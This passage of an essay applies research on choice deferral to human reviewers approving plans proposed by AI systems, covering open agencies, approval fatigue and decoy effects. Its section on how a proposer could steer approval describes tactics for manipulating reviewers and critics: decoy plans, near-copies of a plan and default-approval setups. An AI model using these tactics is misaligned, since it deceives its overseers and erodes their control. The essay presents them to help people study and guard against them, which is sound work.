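Existing experiments, taken together, favour two thresholds, but they differ in much besides the appeal of the first option. To isolate the effect of that appeal, an experimenter should randomly assign people to a price and to one product or two, with a fixed sum of cash as the no-choice option, as in the 1992 pen experiment. About 600 people in each group would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 52 per cent, like the one in the example with two flats.

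## What deferral means when people review plans proposed by AI

AI systems can draft plans for writing software, moving data or building a factory, and a human reviewer has to decide whether those plans go ahead. A system can write a second plan almost as easily as the first, so reviewers can end up like Schelling in the bookshop, with two good options and no obvious way to choose between them.

### Proposers, critics and a person who decides

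Eric Drexler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed an arrangement for large tasks that he calls an open agency. The alternative he has in mind is a single AI agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and then acts on them. An open agency divides the work:

1. Several AI models receive a goal and limits such as a budget, and propose different plans.
2. Other AI systems compare and criticise the plans.
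3. A person chooses.
4. Further AI agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while separate systems monitor the results and suggest revisions.

In *Role Architectures*, a later essay, Drexler writes that "choice is a human function", which AI systems support by evaluating and explaining. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his summary of a series of essays, compares this to how human institutions reach the Moon, with planning teams offering alternatives, decision-makers choosing, and separate units carrying out limited tasks. Drexler expects most proposals to go unused, so rejecting one is normal. None of the three essays discusses a reviewer who likes two plans and approves neither.

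Each of the reviewer's possible responses resembles something that people did in an earlier experiment.

| Reviewer's response | Closest experiment | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a plan | Physicians accept a drug that an alert suggests | More accepted when the alert listed two or more drugs than when it listed one |
| Asks for another plan | Participants pay $1 to add a third gamble | More paid when the second gamble was a rival than when it was dominated |
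| Asks for time or information | Students wait to learn more about CD players | More waited when a good rival was added |
| Leaves things as they are | Students keep $1.50 instead of taking a pen | More kept the cash when a second prize was added |

The physicians resemble reviewers most closely, because they were professionals, they received the suggestion from a computer, and the current plan stayed in place if they declined. But they chose among similar drugs, whereas an open agency is meant to produce plans that differ. No experiment seems to have tested whether reviewers defer more when shown two AI plans than when shown one, so any prediction about them is an inference from other kinds of choice.

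In machine learning, "learning to defer" means that a model hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines a related situation, in which an AI adviser sometimes withholds advice. Choice deferral differs from both because it is the person who holds back. Machine and human deferral can also occur together, as when a model passes its hardest cases to a reviewer who puts them off, leaving them undecided.

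### Whether to ask for another plan

Suppose new plans are worth anywhere from 0 to 100 points with equal likelihood, and the best plan in hand is worth 80. A new plan has a one in five chance of beating 80, and when it does, it beats it by 10 points on average. The reviewer can ignore a worse plan, so one more plan gains 2 points on average. If the best plan in hand is worth b, the average gain is

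(100 − b)² / 200

The reviewer should ask for another plan only if the expected benefit outweighs the extra effort. Most of that effort is likely to be the time spent reading and checking the new plan.

If the system had offered two plans worth 80, the best plan would still be worth 80, so a third would still add 2 points on average. If checking a plan subtracts 3 points, a reviewer who asks for a third because the first two are tied loses 1 point on average, and four times in five the third plan is no better and the tie remains. If the second plan had been worth 90, a third would have added only half a point on average.

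This calculation assumes that the reviewer knows how good a plan can be. Suppose instead that the reviewer initially thinks the system's plans are equally likely to range up to 100 or up to 200. A plan worth about 80 is twice as likely to turn up if the limit is 100. After one such plan, the reviewer should put the chance of the lower limit at two in three, and after a second, at four in five. The second plan therefore lowers the average gain from asking again from about 13 points to about 9. It suggests that 80 is near the best the system can do, unless it is just the first plan reworded, whereas a second good encyclopedia could be a reason to look further.

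### When closeness is a reason to wait

A tie can justify waiting when the estimates behind it are uncertain. Suppose plan A appears to be d points better than plan B, but the true difference is equally likely to be d + s or d − s, and a test would reveal which. If s is smaller than d, A is better either way and the test is useless. If s is larger, the test has an even chance of showing that B is better by s − d points.

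How much this matters depends on whether the reviewer can change course. Suppose that carrying out A would soon reveal the mistake and that switching to B would then cost k points. Approving A without a test can never lose more than k, so the test is worth

½ × the smaller of (s − d) and k

The table gives the value of the test in points when s is 10.

| Apparent lead of plan A | Switching is impossible | Switching costs 4 points | Switching is free |
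|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Closeness makes waiting worthwhile in the first column but hardly matters in the last. The dollar value of a point depends on the stakes. Testing two tied, irreversible plans is worth $500 if a point is worth $100, and $50,000 if a point is worth $10,000. If the reviewer is sure that the plans are equally good, s is zero and delay has no value, however important the decision.

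*Role Architectures* recommends carrying out plans in small steps that remain open to review and revision. This moves decisions towards the right-hand column of the table, where a reviewer has less reason to defer. But some first steps, such as deleting the only copy of a file or sending a message to every customer, can't be undone.

### Deferral as a safe default and as a decision with costs

Reviewers have good reason to defer when in doubt. They usually know more about the present situation than about the results of a new plan, and a plan may contain a harmful step that neither they nor the AI critics have noticed. Asking for a replacement takes little effort. Drexler adds that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection, and rejecting them also gives the proposing systems an incentive to explain their plans clearly.

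Evidence from programming suggests that people often approve too readily. Claude Code, a programming tool made by Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

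Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The software site Hyrax describes more worrying results from a test with dangerous commands. Testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent, while an automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published its figures to support a switch to automatic approval, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly.

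Hyrax also reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. But plans also contain more that can be wrong, and a user who rejects one may only want a revised version. The contrast is still a reason to ask people to review whole plans instead of many small steps.

The opposing view is that leaving things as they are is also a decision, and sometimes a bad one. Suppose a company has two good plans for fixing a security flaw. If each day with the flaw open does 2 points of harm, a test with a benefit of 5 points is justified if it takes two days but not three. Omission bias may lead reviewers to overlook this harm, because a reviewer who approves a plan that fails is easier to blame than one who left a known problem alone. A habit of deferring when in doubt also gives power to anyone who benefits from the status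 quo and can create doubt.

These two views conflict less than they seem to. The argument for a safe default concerns plans that might do harm, and it applies to one plan as much as to two. If a reviewer would have approved either plan alone after the same checks, the existence of the other doesn't make it more dangerous. The exception is when the plans contradict each other on a matter of fact. If one assumes that a database has a backup and the other assumes that it has none, at least one is based on a mistake, and the reviewer would not have learned this from either plan alone.

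### Several AI suggestions at once

Recent studies of multiple AI suggestions mostly measure accuracy or satisfaction. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave people advice from one, three or five AI models, each correct 70 per cent of the time. The 260 participants in this part of the study first made a prediction, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then read the advice and answered again. In two of the three tasks, people answered more accurately with advice from three models than from one. For income, accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 per cent. Advice from five models did not improve accuracy further.

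When people in the income task disagreed with a panel of three advisers, they switched to its answer 84 per cent of the time if it was unanimous and 44 per cent if it was split. People who had started with the right answer kept it only 21 per cent of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60 per cent when the panel was split and its majority was wrong. With five advisers split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task.

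These advisers resemble an open agency's critics more than its proposers, because they all answered the same question. A reviewer whose critics split almost evenly might well want to defer, but Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had to give one of two answers. The results suggest that a reviewer should be wary of unanimous critics, especially if they are copies of the same model and so likely to make the same mistakes.

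Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Decisions with ChatGPT*, varied the number of options instead. They asked people to imagine that ChatGPT had recommended 3, 30 or 60 popular songs. The average intention to buy one of them was 3.3 out of 7 with 3 songs, 3.5 with 30 and 3.8 with 60. In another experiment, about places to visit in Kyoto, the average intention to visit rose from 4.8 with 3 places to 5.3 with 70 when the list came from ChatGPT, but fell from 5.6 to 5.2 when the list came from a friend. Neither change quite reached statistical significance, but the difference between them did.

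People may tolerate long lists from an AI system because they expect it to produce them. But a reviewer can usually approve only one plan, unlike a traveller choosing from a list of places in Kyoto, who can visit several. *Ceci N'Est pas un Drone* (2025) found that a large number of options weakened designers' judgement when they had to evaluate the options themselves, and recommends limiting how many a design tool shows at once.

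One study, *LikeThis! Empowering App Users to Submit UI Improvement Suggestions Instead of Complaints* (2026), included a real way to decline. Users who had a problem with an app saw several AI-generated improvements and could submit one to the developers or answer "I like none". They submitted 68 and cancelled four times. In two cases the users found that no suggestion solved their problem, and in the other two they felt the system had misunderstood them. All four therefore look like rejections of poor options, with no sign that anyone was torn between good ones. However, submitting a suggestion committed users to very little, which would make refusals rarer than in a review of a costly plan.

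*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) comes closest to the work of a reviewer. An AI agent drafts a single plan with numbered steps, the user can help revise it, and the agent then carries it out one main step at a time. Researchers could adapt this by giving a random half of users a second draft of similar quality, along with buttons to request another draft or do nothing.

### How a proposer could steer approval

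Whoever writes the plans can influence the reviewer's decision by choosing which alternatives to include. Suppose an AI system favours plan A, which takes ten days and costs $50,000, over plan B, which takes six days and costs $80,000. It could add a third plan that takes eleven days and costs $50,000. This plan is worse than A because it takes a day longer for the same price, so it gives the reviewer an easy reason to prefer A. The students in Dhar's research deferred less when an inferior product appeared beside a good one, so the extra plan might also lead a reviewer to approve A when they would otherwise have waited.

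Adding a good rival plan is a less dependable tactic. If reviewers behave as the model with two thresholds predicts, a rival will increase approvals where reviewers reject most plans offered alone, and reduce approvals where they accept most of them. A system trained to win approvals could come to propose whichever mix of plans had won approval before, even if it had no information about these effects and nobody intended it to manipulate reviewers.

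AI advice doesn't necessarily protect people from a decoy. BIT, a behavioural research company, tested this in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Half also saw a decoy, the print edition alone for the same price as the expensive subscription.

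| AI advice | Chose the cheap subscription without the decoy | Chose it with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 68% |
| Shown by default | 85% | 55% |

The percentages are approximate because they come from BIT's statistical model. Without AI advice, the decoy did not make the expensive subscription more popular, so the people it drew from the cheap one must have taken the decoy. With AI advice, the cheap subscription lost about three times as much support. The chatbot often identified the decoy and explained that it was there to push people towards the expensive subscription, but recommended that subscription anyway as the logical choice from a direct comparison.

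Many people dropped out instead of waiting for the chatbot. Only 70 per cent of those who saw advice by default finished, compared with 94 per cent of those without it, and BIT calculates that in the worst case this dropout could account for the whole observed difference. If the result holds, it is awkward for an open agency, whose critics are supposed to clarify trade-offs. Buyers of diamonds often failed to notice that one stone dominated another, and a reviewer could likewise miss that one long plan dominates another. A critic that points this out may produce the decoy effect.

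Adding an option can also change the critics' choices. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested an AI model on sorting questions from bank customers into categories. Most kinds of added category changed the model's top choice in 5 to 6 per cent of cases, but a clone changed it in 15 per cent of all cases and 31 per cent of those that were already close. An added category that resembled a wrong answer drew support away from that answer, much as the second Beethoven recording split the Beethoven purchases. This is consistent with regularity, but a proposer could exploit it to defeat a plan by submitting near-copies of that plan.

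A proposer could also make the critics' advice worse by giving them too many plans. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models chose less accurately as the number of options grew, in tests with up to 640. Reasoning step by step and comparing options in pairs sometimes helped, but accuracy still fell as the list got longer.

The proposer or its designers may also control what happens if the reviewer does nothing. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), AI suggestions appeared automatically in people's text, and some writers came to see keeping them as the default. If a plan proceeds unless someone stops it, an undecided reviewer approves it by waiting, so anything that makes the decision harder makes the plan more likely to go ahead.

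An organisation can check for decoys by leaving out the extra plan in a random half of reviews. If reviewers approve plan A more often when the extra plan is present, they are violating regularity, and either they learned something about A from the extra plan or it swayed them without informing them. Detecting a rise in approvals from 50 to 60 per cent would take about 385 reviews with the extra plan and 385 without it. A simpler precaution is to have a system that did not write the plans remove dominated ones before the reviewer or the critics see them.

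### What people mean when they don't choose

AI systems that learn from people's choices also have to interpret what it means when people decline to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) studied this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. In a first study, 60 participants had to pick a patient in each of 15 pairs, while 62 others could also answer that they would flip a coin.

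| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | not allowed |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

When everyone had to choose, the more popular patient received 83 per cent of the votes. In the group that could also choose a coin flip, that patient's share was 89 per cent if the flips are ignored, and 77 per cent if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. To match the first group, about 71 per cent of the flips would have to count for the more popular patient. Many people who asked for a coin flip therefore seem to have had a preference that they did not want to act on. For example, when the only difference between two patients was that one had three drinks a week and the other four, people overwhelmingly chose the lighter drinker if they had to choose, but most preferred a coin flip if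 they could have one.

McElfresh and colleagues then tried to predict when each person would flip a coin. In their simplest model, the probability is

P(flip) = e^λ / (e^λ + e^D + e^−D)

where D is the difference in value between the patients and λ measures how readily the person flips. If λ is 1, a person flips 58 per cent of the time when the patients are equally deserving and 27 per cent of the time when D is 2. Other models assume that people flip for other reasons. The researchers fitted all of them to the answers of 106 people who had each seen 40 pairs and chosen a coin flip at least once.

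| When the person tends to flip a coin | People this model fitted best |
|---|---|
| The patients are close in value | 29 |
| Both patients have a strong claim | 22 |
| The patients are far apart in value | 11 |
| Neither patient has a strong claim | 8 |
| Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 |

A neural network fitted another 30 people best, but it usually predicted their remaining answers badly. Two standard models accounted for the last six people. The results favour Dhar's idea of closeness over Tversky and Shafir's idea of conflict. However, the conflict model is crude, since it requires the better patient to win on all three of age, alcohol and dependants, and the researchers fitted each person's model to only 20 answers. The clearest finding is that people differ, so an AI that proposes plans will often be wrong if it treats every refusal as a sign that the plans are bad,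 or that they are equally good.

Flipping a coin also differs from choice deferral because one of the patients still gets the kidney. The equivalent for a reviewer would be a button marked "either", which would let a plan go ahead without making the reviewer invent a preference.

### Changes that might help reviewers

Dhar's students deferred less often when choosing between close options after they had put a dollar value on each difference. Reviewers could do something similar before they see any plans. If a reviewer has decided that finishing a day sooner is worth $5,000, the four days plan B saves are worth $20,000. Plan B costs $30,000 more, so plan A is $10,000 ahead. Setting this value first also makes it harder for a proposer to get its favourite plan approved by emphasising whichever attribute favours it. The reviewer may get the value wrong, though, and a firm number can hide uncertainty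 about what matters.

When the plans still look about equally good and the estimates are uncertain, a small trial of both may show which is better. A company moving customer records to a new system could move a few hundred under each plan and compare the errors. Some of the work then gets done while the reviewer decides. But small trials reveal common problems better than rare ones. If a plan damages one record in 1,000, a trial with 100 records will miss the fault about nine times in ten.

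A reviewer who still wants to defer could record why, because different reasons call for different next steps.

| Reason for deferring | Next step |
|---|---|
| A better plan probably exists | Ask for another, if the expected gain exceeds the cost |
| One plan is probably better, but it is unclear which | Run a test, and set a date for the decision |
| Neither plan is good enough | Tell the proposer what is missing |
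| The plans are equally good | Pick either |

It is uncertain whether writing down a reason improves decisions. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes an experiment on whether written justification makes students less likely to accept AI writing suggestions uncritically. Its materials include four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. This mix is useful because a writing requirement that only made people reluctant would lower acceptance of both kinds. A test with reviewers would need the same mix of good and bad plans.

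If Shafir and colleagues are right that people defer when they can't justify preferring one option, asking reviewers to justify their approvals could make them defer more often when choosing between two good plans. Asking for a reason only when they defer would make approving easier than deferring, even for plans they had barely read.
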